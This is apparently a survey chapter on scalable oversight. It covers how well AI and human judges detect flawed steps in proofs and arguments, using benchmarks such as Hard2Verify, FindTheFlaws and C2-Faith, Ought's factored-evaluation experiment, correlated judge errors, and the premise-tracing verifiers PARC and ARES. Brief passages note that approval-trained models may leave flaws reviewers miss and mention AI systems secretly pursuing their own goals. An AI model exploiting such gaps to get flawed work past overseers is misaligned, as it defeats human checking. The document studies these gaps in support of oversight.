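Every judge in the table did best at deciding whether a solution contained an error and worst at identifying the first error. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on whole solutions, higher than any of the 2026 scores on the same measure. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the two teams used different prompts and different limits on how long a model could think.

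Step-level verifiers that scored well on easier material did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Weak judges failed mostly by accepting faulty steps. The published averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but flagged about 44% of the faulty ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged about 10% of the faulty steps.

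gpt-oss-120B labelled steps more accurately when it reasoned at high instead of low effort. Its F1 score, which here combines the shares of correct steps accepted and faulty steps flagged, rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller model did not help, probably because the quick judgements tended to miss the same errors. Some judges also located the first error better when they had to label every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

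### Missed errors and false alarms

Many of the errors that AI judges miss are claims with too little support. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 set out to cover all cases but left some out. Human annotators rejected both steps, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted both. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that judges sometimes repeat a proof's faulty reasoning or invent the justification it lacks. A stricter step-by-step prompt made judges reject sound proofs more often.

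Inserting errors makes false alarms easier to measure, because the original step is available for comparison. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 PRM800K solutions in which annotators had approved every step. A model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. In the first experiment, judges saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In the second, they read the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Both experiments also included the unaltered solutions.

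| Judge | One step: faulty steps flagged | One step: sound steps flagged | Whole solution: exact step found | Whole solution: sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faulty steps, but it also flagged almost 30% of the sound ones. False alarms were much more common when the judges read whole solutions, perhaps because each extra step gave them another chance to raise one. When the judges flagged an altered solution, they tended to place the error slightly too early, and 76% to 81% of their guesses were within two steps of it. An overseer could use these guesses to decide where to look, but they are too imprecise to show which step to penalise.

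These models were fairly old, and the test's artificial errors probably made it easier. Each rewrite changed only one step, so the later steps still relied on the original result. If a rewrite turned "5! = 120" into "4! = 24", for example, the rest of the solution could contradict it by still using 120. After a natural error, the later steps are usually consistent with the mistake.

o4-mini caught errors in symbols more often than errors in words. It caught 93% of the rewrites that changed only numbers and 95% of those that changed an operator such as a plus sign, but 81% of the moderate rewordings, although there were only 37 of these. The steps it wrongly accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols and more procedural words such as "let" and "substitute".

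Mittal and Arike also read o4-mini's explanations. When it correctly rejected a step, it used the language of entailment, such as "does not follow". When it wrongly accepted one, it used phrases such as "a valid next step", which they interpret as a sign that it accepted the step because it was plausible, without checking that it followed. This evidence is weak, because any judge who accepts a step will tend to say that it follows, and some of the wrong acceptances did say "directly follows". Testing whether the wording helps identify wrong acceptances would require comparing them with correct ones.

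Judges were also lenient when steps were missing. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the three judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which could see the missing steps, gave a reference score of 2.2. Some of the judges' leniency may be reasonable, since some of the gaps were probably harmless.

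Models that catch more flawed proofs can also reject more good ones. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) includes 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, chosen because an AI verifier had been uncertain about them. Experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often not the fatal one, and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The table's last column counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis. Another model checked for this agreement, and its decisions matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

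| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them, it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as an error. Among the flawed proofs GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% contained reasoning errors such as unjustified leaps or false claims, and 22% had structural errors such as an unfinished argument. These percentages don't show that such errors are the hardest to catch, because they may be the most common.

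On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof-writing skill and the overall judging score was only 0.21, partly because some models that wrote strong proofs rejected too many valid ones.

### Have judges found the real flaw?

In Kong and colleagues' test, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. A correct verdict is enough to reject a bad argument, but an overseer who wants to keep the good parts also needs to know which part is bad.

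Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws* around this question. They argue that researchers studying how to supervise AI systems have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and have much less often checked whether judges who reject a solution have identified its real problem. A judge who rejects a solution for the wrong reason may be relying on a rule of thumb that will fail on harder questions.

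Their collection has five parts, and three of them consist of complete solutions:

- The medical set contains a model's own answers to exam questions, most of them chosen because the model got them wrong, with reviews by clinicians.
- The science set contains postgraduate questions with deliberately deceptive solutions. A model drafted these, and experts revised most of them to make the errors harder to spot.
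- The theorem set contains problems from mathematics, science and finance, with errors that a model inserted and the researchers checked.

Each cell in the table gives the share of flawed solutions that the judge rejected, then the share in which it described the same error as the experts.

| Judge | Medicine | Science | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% / 66% | 96% / 62% | 99% / 75% |
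| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% / 54% | 92% / 65% | 95% / 64% |
| GPT-4o | 48% / 30% | 75% / 41% | 82% / 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% / 5% | 68% / 31% | 85% / 48% |
| One clinician | 44% / 34% | – | – |

On the science questions, o3-mini rejected almost every flawed solution but found the error that experts had identified in fewer than two-thirds of them. It also rejected 44% of the correct solutions. A judge that rejects so many correct solutions will also reject many flawed ones for reasons unrelated to their real flaws.

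The gap is partly due to how the judges were scored. In the science and theorem sets, a description counted only if it matched the first error the experts had recorded, and a judge might have found a different real flaw. To estimate the effect of this rule, Recchia and colleagues showed a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side and asked it for the first error. It agreed with the experts on 74% of the science solutions and 93% of the theorem ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65% in science is therefore close to the highest score the test allows, while the best theorem score, 75%, is well below it. The clinician's low scores should also be read with caution, because the medical questions were hard enough that clinicians often disagreed with one another. In the 2026 edition of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues), newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were only slightly better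 than o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respectively.

The fourth part, CELS, most closely matches the problem of correct steps inside misleading arguments. Models argued for both possible answers to each of 113 questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammatical rules. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and the tests used only the sentences on which they agreed. Other experts labelled a sample of these sentences to provide a human baseline.

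| Subject | Sentences labelled correctly: best model | Sentences labelled correctly: experts | Flaws correctly described: best model | Flaws correctly described: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 91% | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| Law | 89% | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 84% | 92% | 72% | 87% |

The best models matched the experts at labelling sentences in surgery and law, but not in Lojban. Other models accepted far too many flawed sentences. In law, GPT-4o accepted 96% of the correct sentences but flagged only 56% of the flawed ones. The human figures for surgery are rough because they are based on only 39 flawed sentences.

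The last part of the collection covers programming. Judges read a problem, a proposed program, and an argument about whether the program works. Some arguments had the correct conclusion but flawed reasoning. In 24% of 314 such cases, o3-mini, the best-performing model, described the flaw that a human annotator had recorded. A second human annotator did so in 26%. In most of these cases, only one of the two annotators had noticed any flaw, so the low scores may mean that the flaws were debatable as well as hard to see.

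## Can an argument be judged by showing each person only one step?

To trace everything behind a conclusion, a judge must be able to follow the whole argument, and some arguments are too long or too technical for the people who have to rely on them. *Factored evaluation* divides the work among many judges. Someone who knows the material lays out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and their evidence at the bottom. Each judge sees only one step of the tree and says whether it holds. A fixed rule then combines the answers into a verdict on the main claim.

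In the lamp argument, one judge would see "The shop had 40 lamps and sold 30, so 20 remain" and reject it. Another would see "20 lamps remain and sell for £10 each, so they bring in £200" and accept it, having no reason to question the 20. Steps 1 and 2 would also pass. This method credits the sound inferences but still rejects the £350 profit, because that figure depends on a step that failed. A judge who never sees the later steps also can't be misled into accepting an early mistake because those steps are consistent with it.

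The cost is that each judge knows very little about the subject of the argument, and may not know what is missing.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried this with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, 2020). An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes.

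Each argument came in three versions:

- At *depth 0*, judges saw only the main claim.
- At *depth 1*, they saw the main claim with quotes for and against it.
- At *depth 2*, the main claim rested on subclaims and each subclaim rested on quotes. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotes.

At least four judges gave each step a probability between 0% and 100%. The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. A depth-2 tree had about four steps and 32 judgments on average.

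Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims in the original set. So any success at greater depth had to come from the arguments rather than from what people already knew about the films.

Under the *weakest-link rule*, Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, the researchers compared a chosen percentile of the judges' answers with a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges the most influence. The table shows four settings for the depth-2 trees. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share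 of verdicts that were right.

| Percentile of judges' answers | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the first setting, the judges accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. That may be acceptable to an overseer whose main worry is being misled, and Ought cared most about precision. But the researchers picked this setting after seeing the data, because it had the highest recall of any setting with precision above 80%. Its precision of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on new reviews. The last two settings were barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would give an accuracy of 0.51.

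It is also unclear whether the second level of the tree helped. The depth-1 versions, again with fitted parameters, had a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought does not claim that the two depths differ, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Because the pool of participants was small, many of them judged several steps of the same tree instead of only one, although the researchers excluded people who said this had influenced them.

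The results depend so heavily on the setting because judges often gave widely different answers to the same step. For most steps the average answer was above 50%, even where the claim was false, so averaging the judges would have let more false claims through. The settings with high precision instead let almost any sceptical judge block a claim. Under the first one, a claim was accepted only if hardly any of its 32 or so judgments fell below 23%.

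Still, the judgments contained some information. At the 25th percentile, the weakest step scored below 25% in nine of the trees with false claims and in only one of the trees with true claims.

### The context problem

Ought also examined each mistake in the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. The researchers list nine false claims that the judges accepted, although a precision of 0.60 implies eight. For eight of the nine, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. For eight, at least one step was too complicated, and seven had both problems. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three of the mistakes, and badly chosen rebuttals contributed to two. Three of the nine claims may not have been false.

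In one tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them gives the *political statement* as the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had enough information to notice this gap but missed it. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because no quote from the review could show that a subclaim was missing.

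Other gaps were invisible from where the judge sat. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described a film about "slumming brats". Readers of the whole review learn that one of them has a college degree, and that the reviewer is calling adults immature. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotes and t the full text. Then

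P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the claim, and a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. To lower the judge's estimate from 0.6 to 0.1, the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of 3/2 × 9 = 13.5. If a single sentence does that, the rebuttal can quote it. But suppose the evidence is spread over ten passages, each of which independently shifts the odds by a factor of 1.3. Together they are enough, since 1.3¹⁰ is about 13.8. A rebuttal with room for only one passage lowers the estimate from 0.6 to about 0.54. In the experiment, rebuttals had 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000.

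A judge who answers 60% here has correctly answered the question they were shown. Asking more judges, or better ones, wouldn't help, because they would be right to give the same answer. Suppose two reviews both contain the quotes about kids and brats, but one is of a film about teenagers and the other is of a film about adults. The step looks identical in both cases, so any judge who sees only the step must treat them the same way, and will be wrong about one of them.

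The same holds for the corrected lamp argument that leaves out £300 for delivery. "The shop took £850 and the lamps cost £600, so it made £250" looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the delivery bill. A careful judge might ask whether there were other costs, but only someone with access to the shop's records can answer.

Ought suggested letting rebuttals make their own claims, backed by quotes, so that the second expert could say "these people are adults" and defend it. Ought had not tested this when it published.

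### True statements that mislead together

AI judges have similar trouble when they check a text one fact at a time. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built misleading stories without inventing any events. They had a model list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, then retell them in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. In the retelling, she goes out with John first, and this appears to provoke Mike's violence.

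They then tested how well automatic checkers separated the accurate summaries from the misleading ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and checks each one against the source, scored 50.5. The model behind it, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.2 when it compared the whole summary with the whole source. That is also poor, though newer models would probably do better. But a better model can't fix the fact-by-fact method, because even a perfect checker would approve each event in the misleading version. The judges also need a question about the order of events, and Zheng, Lapata and Pan improved the scores by adding one.

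Omissions have a similar remedy if someone knows what a complete answer should contain. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In one set of 200 incomplete candidates, every claim could be correct, but half of the reference's answers were missing. The table shows how often the judges recognised these candidates as only partly supported under each set of instructions.

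| Judge | Check each claim in the candidate | Judge the candidate as a whole | Check that each claim in the reference is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 46.5% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

These judges had the full reference throughout, so lack of access doesn't explain their failure. A judge who checks the candidate's claims one by one never reaches a claim that the candidate left out. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the second set of instructions mentioned completeness and the first did not. The third method also had an advantage, since its question is almost exactly what the labels measure. When Zhang instead used candidates that repeated common misconceptions, checking each of the candidate's claims worked at least as well as judging the whole.

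Most arguments that an overseer has to judge have no reference answer to split, so someone who knows the subject would have to list what a complete argument must cover.

### Combining the answers

Suppose now that no evidence is missing and each judge only has to decide whether a step follows. The overseer still needs a rule for combining these verdicts into one verdict on the whole argument. Let d be the probability that a judge flags a flawed step, and f the probability that a judge flags a sound one. Assume the judges' mistakes are independent.

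Under the weakest-link rule, the overseer accepts an argument only if nobody flags anything. A sound argument with n steps has to avoid n false alarms, so the overseer accepts it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

An argument with a single flaw gets through if one judge misses the flaw and the other n − 1 judges raise no false alarm. The probability of that is

(1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the results for judges who catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 2% of sound steps. The last column shows what the flawed argument would score if the overseer instead averaged the step labels and every label were correct.

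| Steps | Sound argument accepted | Argument with one flaw accepted | Average label of the flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Even with perfect judges, averaging can hide a fatal mistake, because one flaw in an n-step argument changes the average by only about 1/n. A false conclusion that rests on 19 correct steps and one fatal mistake scores 0.95, and a longer argument with one mistake scores higher. With the imperfect judges above, an overseer who accepted any 20-step argument with at least 90% of its steps approved would accept 99% of the sound arguments and 96% of the flawed ones. The average is therefore nearly useless as a test of the conclusion, though it is a reasonable summary of how much good work an argument contains.

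The weakest-link rule has the opposite problem. False alarms make it reject a third of sound 20-step arguments and 87% of sound 100-step ones. These figures assume a 2% false-alarm rate, which is optimistic. In Mittal and Arike's test, o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of sound steps when it judged one step at a time. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, the rule would accept only 11% of sound 20-step arguments.

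Dividing the first formula by the second gives (1 − f)/(1 − d), because n cancels. With these judges, a sound argument is 4.9 times as likely to pass as one with a single flaw, whatever the length. Acceptance is therefore equally good evidence for short and long arguments, but long arguments are accepted much less often. How much the overseer should believe an accepted argument also depends on what share of the arguments were sound before judging. If half are sound and the rest have one flaw each, 83% of those accepted are sound. If only one in ten is sound, the figure is 35%.

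Neither rule suits every tree. Rejecting an argument for its weakest step makes sense only if the conclusion needs that step. When several subclaims each support a conclusion independently, one bad subclaim may not matter. Similarly, the shop's profit in the lamp argument follows from steps 1 and 2, whether or not step 3 is correct. The tree therefore has to record which steps are needed together and which are alternatives.

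Probabilities complicate the weakest-link rule further. If judges give each of five necessary steps a 60% chance of holding, every step passes a 50% threshold, yet the chance that all five hold is only about 8% if the steps are independent. Adams and Levine (1975) give a limit that doesn't require independence. The probability that a validly drawn conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. Twenty premises that are each 98% certain guarantee a conclusion that is at least 60% certain. With 50 such premises, the guaranteed minimum is 0%, though the conclusion might still be true. A later section covers the related choice developers face between minimums and sums when they turn step scores into training rewards.

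### When judges share their mistakes

Giving each step to several judges can reduce both kinds of error. If five independent judges with the error rates above vote on every step and the majority decides, the overseer accepts more than 99% of sound 20-step arguments and only 6% of 20-step arguments with a single flaw. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the overseer accepts 67% and 14%, the same as with one judge.

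AI judges are some way towards that second case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and measured how far their errors coincided. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number of judges was about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. By this formula, adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 when the correlation is 0.56.

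Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, but their accuracy figures lead to the same conclusion. The three leading models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time.

Using models from different companies did not make errors more independent in this test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and that accurate models shared more than inaccurate ones. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak judges, but their mixed group of 11 was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone. Both studies are about whole answers, so correlations for single steps of an argument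 could be higher or lower.

Judges' mistakes can also cluster within an argument. If false alarms cluster in a few arguments, perhaps ones with unusual notation, the weakest-link rule rejects fewer sound arguments than the formula predicts. But clustered misses can make it accept more flawed ones. If judges each catch 80% of flaws independently, they would miss all three flaws in an argument less than 1% of the time. If the three flaws are of the same kind, and missing one means missing them all, that rises to 20%.

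The value of d may also fall when AI systems write the arguments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to win human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who catches 80% of ordinary flaws might catch 30% of these mistakes. The overseer would then accept 48% of the flawed 20-step arguments, compared with 67% of the sound ones.

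### Is it realistic to split up hard problems?

The best evidence for splitting comes from a task with very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. Each model call handled a single move. The models voted on every move until one option was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

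pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99%, a single call per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in 100 million, which gives a 99% chance of getting through the whole puzzle. The real system used fairly small models and completed the puzzle without an error.

However, the researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and everything that matters for moving a disc correctly fits into a short description. In a film review, by contrast, a sentence ten paragraphs away can reverse the meaning of a quote.

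In an openly one-sided 2022 essay, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most hard problems are more like the film review. Its main evidence comes from everyday work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, yet together they usually write a worse contract than one person who knows both. Companies have strong reasons to solve this kind of problem and mostly haven't. Wentworth also points to an earlier Ought experiment, in which people worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each and passed on their notes. According to one participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually someone would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth grants that production lines divide some problems well. But a plan to make AI safe by dividing up the work needs every important part to be divisible, and one exception could make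 it fail.

Other researchers replied that companies are a poor model for groups of AI systems. One reason was that copies of one model would not compete for promotion. Wentworth answered that most people in bureaucracies already mean well, but persuasive messages still spread further than accurate ones. Another reason was that the same model fills every role, so its developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this difference but wanted people to test it. A separate reply was that large companies clearly achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that this doesn't test the idea, which requires that nobody in the group has to do a large part of the thinking.

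Much of this criticism concerns *solving* problems in pieces. Factored evaluation is less demanding because an expert who has seen everything builds the argument, and only the checking is divided. Ought's judges also passed on only a number, so a persuasive falsehood could not spread from one judge to the next. Wentworth's objection still applies to the argument tree, because whoever builds it decides what each judge sees, and the judges can't tell whether that was the right choice.

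*FormalJudge* (2026) has language models answer narrow yes-or-no questions about what an AI agent did, each from the relevant part of the record. A program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, then combines the answers. This removes mistakes in the combining, but the program can't add a question that nobody thought to ask.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if experts still disagree about some parts. They are more worried about putting the parts back together. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, they can all fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless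 if it is. Ten judges who each approve one paper, taking the theory as given, do not reduce that 20% risk. Someone has to notice the shared assumption and add it to the tree as a separate step.

According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it "remains open" which tasks can usefully be split for oversight. Mathematics is one of the more promising cases, and Wentworth too was more hopeful about it than about questions that depend on facts about the world. To check a mathematical step, a judge usually needs only a few earlier steps, and a verifier can be shown exactly those, as the next section describes. Even in mathematics, the method works only if some judge can recognise the flaw in the step that contains it, and in some long arguments nobody can.

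## How can a verifier tell which steps rest on an earlier error?

A verifier that reads an argument in order sees all the earlier steps, including the false ones, when it judges a new one. It may then treat a false step as support for a later one, as You et al. show in a deliberately simple test. The verifier gets a starting symbol and a list of rules such as "from SG, derive C6", and then reads a chain of derivations. In one chain, step 7 derives SG from AZ, which no listed rule allows. Step 8 then derives C6 from SG by a listed rule. A model that scored the whole chain at once gave step 7 a 0 and step 8 a 1, even though step 7 was the only source of SG.

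Step 8 is locally valid, but an overseer who reads its score as a reason to believe C6 will be misled.

Hiding all the earlier steps doesn't work either. A verifier that saw only the rules and the starting symbol rejected step 5 of the same chain, a sound step that relied on earlier derivations. So a verifier needs some of the earlier steps, and someone has to choose which. Mukherjee et al. choose them by relevance, and You et al. by how likely they are to be sound.

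### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues call their method PARC, for premise-augmented reasoning chains. Let F(s | P) be 1 if the steps in P are enough to check step s, and 0 if they are not. The premises Pᵢ of a step sᵢ are a set of earlier steps with two properties:

- *Verifiability*: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1.
- *Minimality*: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

In the lamp argument, the premises of step 5 (£750 + £200 − £600 = £350) are steps 1, 2 and 4, because each supplies a number used in the calculation. F concerns whether someone could check the step, so false steps have premises too.

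More than one set of steps can satisfy the definition. Step 6, "the shop made a profit", can be checked from step 5 alone or from steps 1 and 2 alone, and both sets are minimal. Step 6 is a propagated error if checked from the first set but correct if checked from the second. The word "so" in the argument indicates that the writer inferred step 6 from step 5, but neither of the definition's two conditions depends on how the writer argued.

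PARC has three stages:

1. For each step, a model reads the question and the argument so far, and lists the earlier steps that the new one uses.
2. A model looks for mathematical errors in the step on its own. It then checks whether the step is consistent with its premises, without seeing the rest of the argument.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as a propagated error.

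In the lamp example, step 3 fails the second stage. Steps 4, 5 and 6 pass it, but the program then marks them as propagated errors because they depend on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 keep their credit.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 607 solutions to math word problems, averaging about seven steps each. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premise links and error labels. When the researchers inspected 71 samples, they disagreed with 4 of the premise links and 5 of the error labels.

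Larger models found most of the premises. Across four sets of problems, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the reference links (its recall), and 70% to 81% of the links it proposed were in the reference (its precision). GPT-4o had a recall of 90% to 94% and a precision of 69% to 86%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, found only 60% to 73% of the links. Asking about every pair of steps separately raised GPT-4o's recall from 94% to 99% on correct solutions to primary-school problems, but lowered its precision from 89% to 75%. When judging pairs, models often named a premise of a premise as if the step used it directly.

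In the main result, the share of steps that a model classifies correctly is 6 to 16 percentage points higher than when it is shown the whole argument so far. Of all 28 combinations of model and problem set, only one got worse, by 5 points, and the largest gain was 17 points. The next table shows where the gain comes from, using primary-school problems that a model had answered wrongly.

| Judge and what it saw | Correct steps identified | Original errors identified | Propagated errors identified |
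|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, argument so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, extracted premises | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, argument so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, extracted premises | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The improvement on propagated errors is large, but some of it may come from removing a confusing choice for the model rather than from hiding irrelevant text. The judge that saw the whole argument had to name the type of error itself, and calling a propagated error a "logical error" counted as a mistake. Under PARC, the program assigns that label.

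Some sound steps also lose credit under PARC. On solutions with correct answers to competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96% to 78%. One likely reason is that false alarms spread along the links. If the model wrongly rejects step 1 of the lamp argument, the program also marks down steps 5 and 6, even if the model judges those two correctly.

### Keeping doubtful claims only some of the time

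PARC treats each premise as either right or wrong, even when the judge was unsure. ARES (autoregressive reasoning entailment stability; You et al.) avoids this by using a doubtful claim as a premise only some of the time.

Let E(C, s) be a model's estimate of the probability that a set of claims C entails step s. Suppose there are n given facts, and the verifier has reached the k-th step of the argument. Any of the n + k − 1 earlier claims may or may not be sound, so the verifier considers every way of keeping some and dropping the rest. The score of the step is its average probability of being entailed:

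τₖ = Σ Pr[α] × E(C(α), sₖ),

where the sum runs over all the possible selections α, C(α) is the set of claims that α keeps, and Pr[α] is the probability of that selection. The number of selections doubles with each claim. With five given facts, the sixth lamp step already has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, so ARES estimates the average by sampling:

1. Keep each given fact with a fixed probability. You and colleagues used 0.95 in their main tests.
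2. Ask the model for the probability p that the kept claims entail the next step, and record p.
3. Keep that step as a premise with probability p, and go on to the following one.
4. At the end of the argument, start again. After N runs, average the recorded values of p for each step.

Take step 4 of the lamps, "the remaining lamps bring in £200". Suppose the model gives step 3, "20 lamps remain", a probability of 0.1, so that one run in ten keeps it. With step 3 among the premises, step 4 is entailed with probability 0.95. Without it, the probability is 0.05. The score of step 4 is

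0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A verifier that took step 3 for granted would have given it 0.95.

You and colleagues also prove how many runs are enough. Each score is an average of N independent values between 0 and 1, so by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an argument of m steps, the chance that any score is that far off is at most m times as large. Keeping this below δ requires

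N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the six lamp steps need 240 runs, and an argument ten times as long needs only 355. But the guarantee covers sampling error alone, so more runs won't correct a score that is wrong because the model misjudged what entails what.

In long arguments, an unsure model also makes propagated errors harder to tell from sound steps. Suppose each step depends only on the one before, and the model always answers 0.95 when a step's support is sound and 0.05 when it isn't. The scores of the propagated errors then rise from 0.14 to 0.18 and reach 0.45 twenty steps after the original error. In an argument with no errors, the scores fall to 0.55 over the same number of steps. The gap is then about 0.10, no bigger than the sampling error that You and colleagues allowed. This drift almost disappears if the model is nearly certain at each step, as it can be when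 the rules are explicit.

This may help explain why the results are excellent on artificial arguments and ordinary elsewhere. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o mini, averaged over sound and unsound steps, where 100 is perfect. ClaimTrees is the test with symbols and rules. The recipe test works similarly, with cooking steps that depend on one another. DeltaBench and PRMBench contain reasoning by language models, although in PRMBench a model inserted the errors.

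| Test | Whole argument at once | One step at a time, all earlier steps as premises | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 62.8 | 49.1 | 90.3 |
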